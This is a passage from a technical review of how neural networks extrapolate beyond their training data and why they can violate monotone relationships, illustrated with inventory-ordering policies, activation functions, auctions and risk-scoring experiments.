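When the training values came from the polynomial, the network that received x did no better. Its error was 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial, so it continued neither function. SINDy, a method that builds a short formula from a list of candidate terms, recovered the polynomial with an error of 0.0% because its assumptions happened to be right. When it was fitted to the sine's values instead, its error against the sine was more than 9,999%.

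A neural network can extrapolate poorly even when a transformation makes the target linear. In another experiment, the target was y = x², with noisy training data for x between 1 and 2 and test inputs up to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output gives the straight line log y = 2 log x. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% on the test range, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

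The optimiser also influences the continuation. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a formula that Domingos published in 2020 for gradient descent with very small steps. After training for a time T, the output at any input x is

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/N) Σ ∫ K_t(x, x_n) g_n(t) dt,

where the sum runs over the N training examples and the integral over training time. Here f_0 is the output before training, and g_n is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. The factor K_t(x, x_n) measures how strongly a correction at x_n also moves the output at x, like the entries of the matrix H in the theory of slow fitting. At an unfamiliar input, the output is therefore its random starting value plus the side effects of corrections at training points.

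Guo and colleagues extend the formula to random batches and to Adam, which changes how much each weight contributes to K_t. Two optimisers can therefore fit the same training data equally well but produce different outputs beyond it. The extension assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Along a ray x = tv from the origin, where v is a direction and t is the distance, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a linear function of t. The sum inside a first-layer unit, w·x + b, becomes t(w·v) + b, which changes sign at most once, at t = −b/(w·v). If the network has one hidden layer, the set of active units is fixed after the last of these sign changes. Each active unit adds a linear function of t, so the output is a straight line from there on. A deeper network also becomes linear eventually, because it has finitely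 many linear pieces.

This argument doesn't establish how far along a ray the output becomes linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) proves a rate of convergence for ReLU networks with two layers of weights trained on squared error. The proof assumes the conditions of the neural tangent kernel: an infinitely wide network, suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitely small training steps. Under these conditions, the slope along the ray approaches a constant β_v, and the distance needed to come within ε of β_v grows in proportion to 1/ε, so doubling the distance roughly halves the bound on the error.

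A rough count of units gives the same rate. An infinitely wide network always has some units whose weights are almost perpendicular to the ray, and these switch very far along it. The share of units that have yet to switch at distance t shrinks roughly as 1/t.

Ordinary networks became linear much closer to the training range than this worst case might suggest. Xu and colleagues varied the depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. As expected, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, Σ|x_i|, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

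A network that continues in a straight line along each ray can still get a linear target β·x wrong, because the slope β_v can be wrong and can differ between rays. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised setting, the network converges to the correct function everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the support of the training data contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a box around the origin. When they trained networks with one input held constant, or with some inputs always positive, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

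An inventory policy with raw inputs fails this condition, since stock and sales are never negative. Subtracting each input's average moves the origin into the middle of the data, but some directions can still be missing, for example if above-average stock never occurs together with above-average sales. A small error in slope then causes a larger error in the output as inputs move further from the data. If a policy should order nothing but its order has a slope of 0.02 with respect to stock at the edge of the data, the order rises to 80 units when stock is 4,000 units beyond that edge.

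### What changes with tanh, sigmoid and GELU units

The activation function determines how a network's output continues far from the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to compute x² between −3 and 3. All of them fitted that range almost exactly.

Beyond x = 3, the edge of the training data, a ReLU network continues at roughly its last slope. Since the slope of x² at 3 is 6, the network's output is about 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. The sigmoid network kept rising for a while and then levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The heights of these plateaus depend on which units still contribute once all have saturated, not on the function's value of 9 at x = 3.

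GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, computes zΦ(z). A single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and approaches zero on the other, but the trained network grew on both sides because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The first group produced a slope of 5.50 far to the right, and the second a slope of −5.93 far to the left. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, compared with 40,000 for x². Rocha and colleagues found the same growth on both sides in 14 of 15 networks of various widths. Close to the data, the GELU network followed the parabola better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

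Tanh units level off as sigmoid units do. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) argue in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side of the data. But the rate depends on the trained weights and can be slow. For example, tanh(0.01x) is still almost linear at x = 30 and only levels off at several hundred. A network's output can therefore still be rising at every input it receives in practice, even if it would eventually level off.

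A network can extrapolate well when its activation function is similar to the target function. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function well when the training range was wide enough to show its shape. Two-layer networks with the activation z² extrapolated a quadratic function, but four-layer ones failed because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. Cosine activations suit periodic targets but were hard to train with many inputs.

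### Drift towards a constant

Networks that take images or text often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to become more alike and approach the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input, such as the average training outcome for squared error or the frequency of each class for a classifier.

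Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The image tasks included recognising everyday objects, estimating age from faces and predicting a continuous quantity from pictures of skin lesions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred photographs, sketches, lesions of patients in other countries and reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the network's predictions on the new inputs generally came to the optimal constant solution. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three different losses.

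Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a loss of signal inside the network. When the network processes training data, the input to a layer lies mostly in the few directions to which the layer's weight matrix responds strongly. Unfamiliar data produces layer inputs that lie partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. This loss builds up from layer to layer until the network's output depends mostly on the constants that the units add. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

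Their theory supports parts of this explanation in a simplified case: deep ReLU networks that separate two classes, with inputs of length at most 1. Training drives each layer towards responding to a single direction, so a signal outside that direction nearly disappears. If the network has a constant in its last layer, that constant depends on the labels of the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It approximates the optimal constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

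Some unfamiliar inputs push predictions away from the constant, possibly because they contain a strong version of a feature the network has learned to detect. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the internal signals grew instead of shrinking, which pushed predictions away from the constant. The age estimates drifted towards the constant when faces were blurred, but moved away from it when random pixels were replaced with noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

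The constant that a network's output drifts towards determines whether the drift is harmless. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes, with 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming any given class is wrong nine times in ten, so its average reward is −3.5. As the predictions drift towards these averages, abstaining becomes the best choice, and the network abstained more often as images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier drifts towards the class frequencies but still names a class, and it received much less reward on the most unfamiliar images.

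For an inventory network that copies past orders, the constant would be the average order. If the network drifted towards that average in an overstocked warehouse, it would order stock that isn't needed. It would also break monotonicity if its order had already fallen to zero at lower stock levels. Rocha and colleagues point out that such a plausible, middling output may be more dangerous than a diverging one because it arouses less suspicion.

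### How both patterns can occur

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by distinguishing between types of network. A classifier's probabilities can't diverge, normalisation layers bound internal signals, and when unfamiliar inputs have many dimensions, the output tends to depend on little but the network's constant terms. They therefore limit their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

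This accounts for part of the difference. But Kang and colleagues also saw the drift in networks that predict unbounded rewards, and they saw signals shrink in networks without normalisation layers. The size of the inputs probably matters as much. Xu and colleagues move inputs along a ray, so the inputs grow without limit. Blurring or rotating a photograph changes its pattern but keeps its pixel values within the usual bounds.

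A ReLU network whose only constant b is in the last layer can show both patterns. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies the signal in every layer by the same number, so the output has the form

f(x) = b + ‖x‖ s(v),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, v is its direction and s(v) is the slope along that direction. Drift towards the constant means that s(v) is small in unfamiliar directions, and linear extrapolation means that the output changes in proportion to ‖x‖ once the direction is fixed. Suppose the slope is 1 in familiar directions and 0.01 in an unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar input of length 10 then moves the output only 0.1 away from b, but one of length 10,000 moves it by 100.

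Straight-line continuation therefore matters more than drift for a policy with a few numerical inputs that can become very large, while drift matters more for policies that take camera images as input.

### Is there a structural limit?

Recent papers disagree about how much of this failure comes from the structure of neural networks. Rocha and colleagues argue that a model is exact outside its training data only if its internal computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that the building blocks of networks are not varied enough. By contrast, *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that networks can extrapolate accurately and stably for a class of very smooth functions. The table compares what each paper covers.

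| Work | Target functions | Networks | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocha and colleagues | Curved functions (failure) and piecewise linear ones (possible success) | Mainly ReLU | Unlimited |
| Dakhmouche and Gorji | Functions that don't level off (failure) | Tanh or sigmoid, one input | In the limit of very large inputs |
| Adcock and colleagues, proofs | Holomorphic functions and operators (success) | Specially constructed tanh networks | A larger box whose size depends on smoothness |
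| Adcock and colleagues, network tests on two formulas | Models of a circuit and a piston (success) | Ordinary tanh networks | Up to 1.3 and 1.4 times the training range |

Rocha and colleagues' argument is strongest for ReLU networks, which can represent piecewise linear functions exactly but no others. More layers or more data improve the fit inside the training range, but the outermost piece remains linear. Rocha and colleagues check this explanation with the absolute value function, |x|. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the corner extrapolates it with almost no error. Accurate extrapolation also requires training data that covers every corner. A network trained on only three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth function has no information about the other 47, even though it could represent all of them.

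By this criterion, the base-stock rule max(S − y, 0) is a favourable case. It has one corner, at S, so a ReLU network trained thoroughly on stock levels both below and above S could extrapolate it correctly to any stock level. In practice, though, stock seldom rises above S under a good policy.

But a model can be inexact and still accurate enough. If a ReLU network follows the parabola's tangent beyond x = 3, its error is (x − 3)². This is 0.01 at x = 3.1, 9 at x = 6 and nearly 39,000 at x = 200. The structural limit therefore prevents a network from continuing the curve correctly at every distance, but it doesn't determine how far the network remains useful.

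Dakhmouche and Gorji's general claim, that a model without enough structural variety must miss some function that fits the data, has weaker support. Their proof covers only models whose outputs satisfy one fixed linear differential equation whatever the weights, which excludes tanh networks with adjustable weights. The step meant to make the missed function fit the data also looks wrong as printed, because it allows only a tiny correction at each data point but treats the remaining error as tiny even where a large correction was needed.

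Their experimental results are more encouraging than their theory suggests. They replaced a sigmoid network with a sum of sigmoid networks of different depths. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh function. On electricity data, the improvement was 23% over the shortest test window and 1% over the longest. The sum still consists of sigmoid units, so it must also level off far enough from the data, and the gains are limited to inputs nearer to it.

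Adcock and colleagues avoid the identifiability problem by assuming that the target is holomorphic, meaning it extends to complex inputs and equals a convergent power series around each point in some region. Two holomorphic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree wherever both extend from it, so the assumption rules out additions such as c·max(0, x − b), which has a corner. They also bound the function's size in the complex region, which limits how quickly a small disagreement on the training range can grow outside it.

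In their setting, each training input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box. The smoother the target is in a given input, the further the box can extend along that input. With m training examples and no noise, the largest error in the box shrinks at least as fast as

(m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

up to a constant factor, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for smoother functions. For p = ½, the error is roughly proportional to 1/m, apart from the logarithm. When the larger box extends the range of every input by the same permitted factor, the rate is the same as inside the training range.

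The result also holds for noisy measurements, although extrapolation amplifies the noise. If every measurement is wrong by at most χ and p = ½, the tightest error bound the theorem gives is proportional to χ^(2/3). For χ = 0.001, this bound is 0.01 times a constant.

In one example, the target is a product of 32 factors, the i-th of which is proportional to 1/(x_i + 1 + 2i²). The target becomes infinite at x_1 = −3, so no method could extrapolate accurately to that point. The theorem guarantees that errors shrink with more data in boxes up to about 1.34 times the training range, and the errors of polynomial fits still shrank at 1.8 times. The function depends less on its later inputs, so the box can extend further along them. For the 32nd input, the theorem allows about 7 times the training range, and polynomial fits still improved with more data at 16 times.

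The networks in the proofs are far from standard. Their hidden weights can take only values that make the network imitate polynomials, and the designer must know the size of the test box beforehand. Adcock and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary 15-layer tanh networks. On a formula for an electrical circuit with six inputs, the error with m training samples fell as m^(−0.40) inside the training range and as m^(−0.19) in a box 1.3 times as wide. At these rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data inside the training range and 38 times as much in the larger box. On a piston model with seven inputs, the exponent was −0.44 inside the training range and −0.21 in a box 1.4 times as wide.

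The guarantees extend to operators, which turn one function into another, such as the permeability of the ground into the pressure of water flowing through it. Test functions can be far from the training data in roughness as well as size, with more fine detail than any training function. Adcock and colleagues trained neural operators on smoothly varying permeability and tested them on permeability with abrupt jumps. The error kept falling as they added training data, though slowly. It also fell in simulations of turbulent fluid that started from rougher flows than those in training. However, a falling error can still be large, and the proofs don't cover the standard neural operators used in these tests.

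The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The guarantee applies only to a suitable network on a bounded box. A ReLU network still gets x² wrong far from the training data, even though x² is holomorphic and so satisfies the smoothness assumption. The guarantee also doesn't cover the base-stock rule, which has a corner and so isn't holomorphic, although a ReLU network can represent that rule exactly.

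### Pretrained models and numbers outside their range

Pretraining on many datasets can give a model an assumption about how a pattern continues before it receives the user's data. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, on the sine problem without changing its weights. Given one full period, it continued the sine with an error of 8.9%. When it was given data from the Taylor polynomial instead, its forecast had an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. It evidently tends to forecast repeating patterns, which helps if the true process repeats but is misleading otherwise.

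They also tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts missing entries in a table from the complete rows. Its error on the sine was 226.2% when it received x and 0.1% when it received sin x and cos x. On the task with x², the error was 85.4% with logarithms and 80.3% without. Logarithms didn't help there because TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training outcomes.

*TabularMath* (2026) reports that a newer version, TabPFN v2.5, extrapolates less rigidly. The benchmark turns school mathematics problems into tables of numbers and tests methods on rows whose answers are larger than any in the training rows. TabPFN v2.5 was the best of nine methods, with a median R² of 0.76 outside the range of training answers and 0.999 inside it. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average test answer. Always predicting the largest training answer would have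 scored −1.67.

The predictions therefore followed the trend beyond the data, but only 7.8% of the answers outside the range were exactly right, and in 70 of the 100 groups of problems none were. Methods based on decision trees, whose predictions can't exceed the largest training outcome, got at most 0.2% right. The difference from Aguilar and colleagues' result may come from the newer version or from the tasks, since x² rises to 25 times its largest training value.

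Transformers can also do regression in context, predicting the output for a new input from a few example pairs in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions. When the training functions were varied enough, the transformers could also handle kinds of linear functions missing from training. This is extrapolation to new functions and doesn't show that transformers can handle inputs from a new range.

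Changing the input range can make a transformer's predictions worse. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1. It was accurate in that range but much less accurate between −1 and 0, even though those inputs were no larger in absolute value. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), the test inputs stayed between −π and π, but predictions became substantially worse when the researchers added ten correct examples from outside that interval to the usual twenty. Both experiments used transformers trained specifically for regression, so large language models may behave differently.

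## How does a monotone relationship become non-monotone in the network?

A network can match a monotone relationship very closely at its training inputs and still have slopes of the wrong sign. Its slope at any point is a sum of positive and negative contributions from its units, and ordinary training penalizes only errors in the network's output, not errors in its slope.

### The slope is a sum over active units

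Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = c + Σ a_k max(0, w_k·x + b_k),

where w_k and b_k are the weights and constant of unit k, and a_k is the weight on its output. A unit is active when w_k·x + b_k is positive, and contributes nothing otherwise. The slope with respect to input x_j is therefore

∂f/∂x_j = Σ a_k w_kj,

where the sum runs over the active units only and w_kj is unit k's weight on x_j. In a deeper network, each term belongs to a path from the input to the output through active units, and equals the product of the weights along that path.

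The slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, and it changes by that unit's whole contribution. Suppose two active units contribute −1.4 and +0.4 to the slope of an order with respect to stock. The slope is −1, as it should be below the target level. If only the first unit switches off at a higher stock level, the slope jumps to +0.4. A correct slope on one piece of the function is therefore little evidence of a correct slope on the next. Some monotone architectures prevent such sign changes by forcing every contribution to have the same sign.

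### What the training loss can detect

The gradient of the squared error contains the difference between the network's output and the correct output, but not the slope. If a network is exact at every training input, the gradient is zero whatever the network's slopes are.

Dense data still limits the slope indirectly, because a wrong slope over a long enough stretch leads to wrong values. Suppose the correct order falls by 1 for each extra unit of stock, while the network's order rises by 0.1. Over 100 units, the gap between the two changes by 110, so the network must be wrong by at least 55 at one end. With training inputs near both ends, that error would add a lot to the loss. Over a stretch of only 1 unit, the network can have the same wrong slope with an error of no more than 0.55, and if the stretch contains no training inputs, the loss doesn't limit the slope there at all.

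A slope with the wrong sign adds much less error where the correct output is flat. If the correct slope is zero and the network's output rises by 0.01 per unit, it rises by only 1 over 100 units, and the error can stay within 0.5. We should therefore expect many small violations of monotonicity in flat regions, even where data are plentiful.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) similarly reports that unconstrained networks reconstructed their data better than monotone ones did, but didn't recover the monotone relationship behind it.

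### Noise in a few tail samples

When training examples are few, noise can make the outcomes fall where the true relationship rises, and a flexible network may copy the fall. For example, log x rises by 0.105 between x = 9 and x = 10. With one measurement at each point and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the second measurement is lower than the first about 35% of the time. With 100 measurements at each point, the second average is lower only about 0.01% of the time. The curve is flatter at larger x, so noise reverses the order more often. Between x = 99 and x = 100, log x rises by only 0.01, and single measurements are in the wrong order about 49% of the time.

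In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), standard networks trained on noisy samples of log x, where the noise grew with x, overfitted the noise and became non-monotone. They also behaved unpredictably in gaps between the training points.

Models other than neural networks can also lose monotonicity. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) describes a simulation in which the effects of two inputs should rise and then level off. The estimated effects violated monotonicity in 5.4% of cases for one input and 21.6% for the other. A further condition, which compares the effects of the two inputs, failed in 69.2% of cases. The proposed explanation is that estimates are noisy in the tails, where data are thin and the true effect has nearly levelled off.

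More data should reduce this kind of violation. *Injective Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks for Transprecision Computing* (2020) studies networks that predict a program's error when its numbers have lower precision. Numerical instability sometimes makes the measured error rise when precision increases. These cases have a larger effect in small datasets, but would be outliers in a large enough one.

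### A unit at the edge of the data

A unit that is active at the last training inputs usually stays active beyond them, so it keeps contributing to the slope there. If noise has tilted the last piece of the fitted function the wrong way, the network extends that tilt beyond the data. In the experiment with log x, for example, noise in the last one or two points largely determined how the unconstrained networks extrapolated.

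A wrong slope can also begin beyond the training data without any noise. If a unit in a network with one hidden layer is inactive at every training input, its gradient is zero and its weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. The unit may become active just past the last training input, and the sign of its contribution to the slope is then random. This follows from the slope formula, but the experiment with log x doesn't test it separately.

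### A runaway order, step by step

An inventory example shows how much damage one such unit can do. Let the correct order be

q*(y) = max(300 − y, 0),

where y is the stock on hand, and let the highest stock in the training data be 320. The network has learned

q(y) = max(300 − y, 0) + 0.3·max(y − 320, 0).

The second term is zero at every stock level up to 320, so the network is exact on all training states.

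Now suppose a customer cancels a bulk purchase and stock rises to 600. The correct order is zero, but the network orders 0.3 × 280 = 84 units. If deliveries arrive at once and the shop sells 60 units per period, stock changes from one period to the next by

y_next = y + q(y) − 60.

| Period | Stock at the start | Order | Sales | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 84 | 60 | 624 |
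| 2 | 624 | 91 | 60 | 655 |
| 3 | 655 | 101 | 60 | 696 |

Each order is larger than the last because stock keeps rising. The turning point is where the order equals sales. Solving 0.3(y − 320) = 60 gives y = 520. Above 320, we can rewrite the stock equation as

y_next − 520 = 1.3(y − 520),

so the distance from 520 grows by 30% every period. Starting from 600, stock passes 1,600 after 10 periods. If the periods are weeks and nobody intervenes, it reaches about 67 million after a year.

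The network can recover from one surplus but fail to recover from a slightly larger one. Stock that starts below 520 drains, but more slowly than it should. Starting from 500, the correct policy orders nothing and brings stock down to 320 in three periods, while the network takes nine periods to reach 320 or below. After that the network orders correctly again, and stock settles at 240 before each order and 300 after it.

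Reducing the wrong slope moves the turning point but doesn't remove it. With a slope of 0.02 instead of 0.3, the order equals sales at a stock of 320 + 60/0.02 = 3,320, and any larger stock still grows without limit. In general, a small disturbance in stock changes by a factor of 1 + ∂q/∂y each period, as long as the shop doesn't run out. Maggiar and colleagues note that the slope of the optimal order lies between −1 and 0, so this factor lies between 0 and 1 and disturbances don't grow. A positive slope makes the factor larger than 1, so disturbances grow.

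The example is constructed, with constant demand and a single wrong unit, but Maggiar and colleagues observed a similar loop in policies trained on grocery sales.

### Drift back towards a constant

A network's output may also start to fall where it should rise because it drifts towards the optimal constant solution on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a risk score should rise with a borrower's debt, and it rises from 0.1 to 0.8 over the familiar range. The average score in training is 0.25. If the score drifts towards 0.25 for borrowers with much larger debts, it falls as debt increases.

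This route is an inference, because Kang and colleagues measured the drift mainly on images and did not check whether any output changed direction as a single input grew. In a ReLU network with a few numerical inputs, the output can move back towards the constant only over a limited range, because it eventually follows a straight line as the input grows.

Networks of tanh units can turn in a similar way, because their units level off at different distances. For example, the function

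f(x) = 2 tanh(x) − tanh(0.1x)

rises up to about x = 2.2, where it reaches 1.73, and then falls towards 1. The first unit has almost levelled off by that point, while the second is still lowering the output. If the training inputs end at x = 2, the function rises at all of them and turns only just outside.

### Unusual combinations of ordinary inputs

A wrong slope can also appear at inputs that look ordinary one by one. Suppose a product's stock y ranges from 20 to 120 units and its weekly sales s from 10 to 90, but high stock and high sales never occur together, so that y + s never exceeds 150 in training. Let most of the network's units contribute −1 to the slope with respect to stock, and let one more unit add

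1.3·max(0, y + s − 150).

That unit is inactive throughout the training data. At y = 100 and s = 90 it is active, and the slope is −1 + 1.3 = +0.3. An engineer who varies stock from 20 to 120 while holding sales at 30 never activates the unit and finds a slope of −1 everywhere.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) warns that simple checks are unlikely to find such violations, because a proper check must rule them out for every combination of inputs in the domain. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The simplest Amazon inventory network has 37 inputs, so testing just one low and one high value of each would take 2³⁷ ≈ 137 billion evaluations.

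The inventory study partly demonstrates this route in trained policies. When orders took two periods to arrive, the inventory state had only two parts, the stock on hand and the next delivery, so Maggiar and colleagues could plot the order quantity against the whole state. The quantity generally fell as either part grew, but not everywhere. When orders took five periods to arrive, they varied the same two amounts and set the other three deliveries in transit to zero. Odd behaviour was more frequent in these states, which a shop that orders steadily would seldom reach.

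These plots cover a few products and include no violation counts. An empty delivery may be rare by itself for a shop that orders every period, so the plots are better evidence of errors in rarely visited states than of errors caused purely by combining ordinary values.

### When the best policy leaves the direction open

Where different actions have exactly the same payoff, the optimum may not determine whether the policy rises or falls. A slope with the wrong sign there isn't necessarily a mistake, even when theory predicts a monotone policy.

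First-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid and the others pay nothing, are a clear case. We expect bidders who value the item more to bid more. Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, prove that in equilibrium (where no bidder can gain by changing their bid) this holds for all bidders except those whose values are so low that they never win. Their result also covers equilibria in which a mediator recommends bidding strategies.

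The proof compares two possible values of the same bidder, v < v′. Suppose the bidder bids b at the lower value and a smaller amount b′ at the higher value. Write P(b) for the probability of winning with bid b and C(b) for the expected payment. Since neither bid can be worse than the other at its own value,

vP(b) − C(b) ≥ vP(b′) − C(b′),

v′P(b′) − C(b′) ≥ v′P(b) − C(b).

Adding the two lines gives

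(v′ − v)(P(b′) − P(b)) ≥ 0,

so the smaller bid b′ must win at least as often as b. But a higher bid can't win less often than a lower one, so the probabilities are equal. Substituting this back into the two inequalities shows that the expected payments are equal too. If the bidder had any chance of winning, the higher bid would cost more. Both probabilities must therefore be zero.

For example, suppose the seller accepts no bid below 10. A bidder might bid 6 when the item is worth 4 to them and 3 when it is worth 7. Both bids lose and cost nothing, so bidding less at the higher value is consistent with equilibrium. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, equilibrium rules this pattern out because bidding 6 would cost more than bidding 3 and still lose.

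Fu and Lin also point out that any such equilibrium can be converted into a monotone one without changing any bidder's expected payoff, so requiring monotonicity doesn't hurt bidders here. They don't study neural networks, but training can't correct a bidding network where the payoff doesn't change at all with the bid, so the network's slope there can have either sign. The slope starts to matter if the rules change. For example, if the seller lowers the minimum bid to 2 and no one else bids, the bidder who values the item at 4 now pays 6 for it.

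### How often do unconstrained networks violate monotonicity?

Researchers usually estimate violation rates by sampling pairs of inputs, because an exact check takes a lot of computation. Sampling can find violations but can't rule them out. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking the monotonicity of an arbitrary trained network is as computationally hard as certifying its robustness, or proving that no allowed change to an input alters the output too much. For networks of sigmoid units, the check is at least as hard as deciding general statements about all real numbers. Existing exact checkers therefore handle only piecewise linear networks.

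Few studies compare how often networks violate monotonicity in dense regions of the data, in sparse regions and outside the data. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) comes closest, using artificial risk-scoring data. Each case is a sequence of 24 exposures, such as a borrower's monthly credit use, and a known formula determines the probability of a bad outcome. The score should never fall when any exposure rises.

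Tan trained three kinds of unconstrained network on 50,000 sequences. The recurrent network and the LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) process the exposures one at a time, while the third receives five summaries of them, such as the mean and the maximum. The table gives the share of tests in which the score fell although exposures had only risen. Risk depends only on the largest exposure under the peak rule, and only on how far that exposure exceeds about 10 under the threshold rule.

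| Network | Rule | All exposures raised at random | One exposure raised | Search for the worst increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Peak | 9.5% | 39.3% | 40.7% |
| LSTM | Peak | 13.7% | 36.7% | 31.3% |
| Summaries | Peak | 8.6% | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Recurrent | Threshold | 40.5% | 42.7% | 62.7% |
| LSTM | Threshold | 31.9% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Summaries | Threshold | 33.5% | 51.8% | 58.8% |

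These rates are very high for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, probably in large part because many input changes don't affect the correct score. Under the peak rule, raising one of the 23 smaller exposures usually leaves the correct score unchanged, so a small error in the network's slope makes its score fall about as often as rise. Raising all exposures together also raises the peak, so the correct score increases and violations are much rarer. Under the threshold rule, raising all exposures together has no effect on the correct score while the peak stays below the threshold, and the rate is again high.

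A violation counts here even if the score falls by little more than one part in a million, so the rates measure how often the direction is wrong, not how much harm this does. Predictive accuracy doesn't reveal these violations. Under the threshold rule, the recurrent network ranked a random bad case above a random good one 71.1% of the time, while the LSTM and Tan's monotone network both did so 71.4% of the time.

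Tan also moved the test inputs away from the training data, using a third rule. This rule combines the peak with a weighted sum of log exposures, with more weight on recent ones. The next table shows the average number of violations per setting for each change. These averages are comparable if every setting used the same number of tests.

| Change to the test inputs | Settings | Recurrent, violations per setting | LSTM, violations per setting |
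|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,302 | 1,182 |
| All exposures multiplied by 1.5 to 8 | 5 | 4,752 | 4,803 |
| Excess over the median multiplied by 2 to 10 | 4 | 3,990 | 4,288 |
| More frequent spikes | 3 | 1,361 | 1,469 |
| 10% to 50% of sequences tripled | 3 | 2,164 | 1,891 |

Violations were about four times as frequent when all exposures were scaled up, which fits the idea that slopes are least reliable beyond the training range. But the correct score also flattens for large exposures because the rule takes logarithms, so a smaller error can reverse the slope's sign. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of missing training data.

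More frequent spikes hardly increased the number of violations. Training sequences had a spike in at most about 5% of their steps, while the most extreme test setting added spikes at a rate of 45%. Most individual values in such a test sequence are familiar, but the combination is unusual. In this task, unusual combinations seem to have caused far fewer violations than unusually large values did.

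Network size had no consistent effect on the number of violations. From the smallest version to the largest, violations rose from 324 to 4,172 for the recurrent network and fell from 1,352 to 794 for the LSTM.

Tan gives no separate rate for sparse regions inside the training data. The experiment with log x shows that noise in a few tail samples can reverse a slope, but no one has measured how often this happens in larger trained networks.

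## What do trained policies do in states they seldom visit?

A trained policy can earn more than established rules and still act badly in states it seldom visits. The bad actions barely reduce its earnings until something, such as a jump in demand, carries the policy into those states. In the inventory study by Maggiar and colleagues, the policies did very well on average, but in some states orders rose as stock rose, and a few policies kept ordering more and more after a shock.

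### High rewards and wrong slopes

This happened in the version of the problem where orders take L periods to arrive and the shop loses any sale it can't fill from the shelf. The state includes the stock on hand and every delivery in transit. For each L, Maggiar and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 simulated products, each with its own prices and costs and a single random demand history.

They compared the networks with the vector base-stock rule, an established heuristic that uses several target levels at once. If orders take two weeks to arrive, there are three targets. The first covers demand over three weeks, up to and including the week the new order arrives, and the rule compares it with all stock on hand and in transit. The second covers the last two of those weeks, and the rule compares it only with stock in transit. The third covers the final week alone, and the rule compares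 it with zero. If the targets are 220, 155 and 90, with 40 units on the shelf and 100 in transit, the gaps are 80, 55 and 90, and the rule orders the smallest, 55. A simple base-stock rule would order 80, because it treats unserved customers as if they would wait for the next delivery.

| Lead time L | Network's average reward | Vector base-stock | Network's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,418.50 | 4,405.93 | 0.29% |
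| 3 | 4,385.43 | 4,345.74 | 0.91% |
| 4 | 4,360.48 | 4,292.26 | 1.59% |
| 5 | 4,336.16 | 4,243.25 | 2.19% |
| 6 | 4,324.03 | 4,198.09 | 3.00% |
| 7 | 4,312.96 | 4,155.59 | 3.79% |

The heuristic had better information. It knew each product's demand distribution, while the network saw only the last 32 periods of demand.

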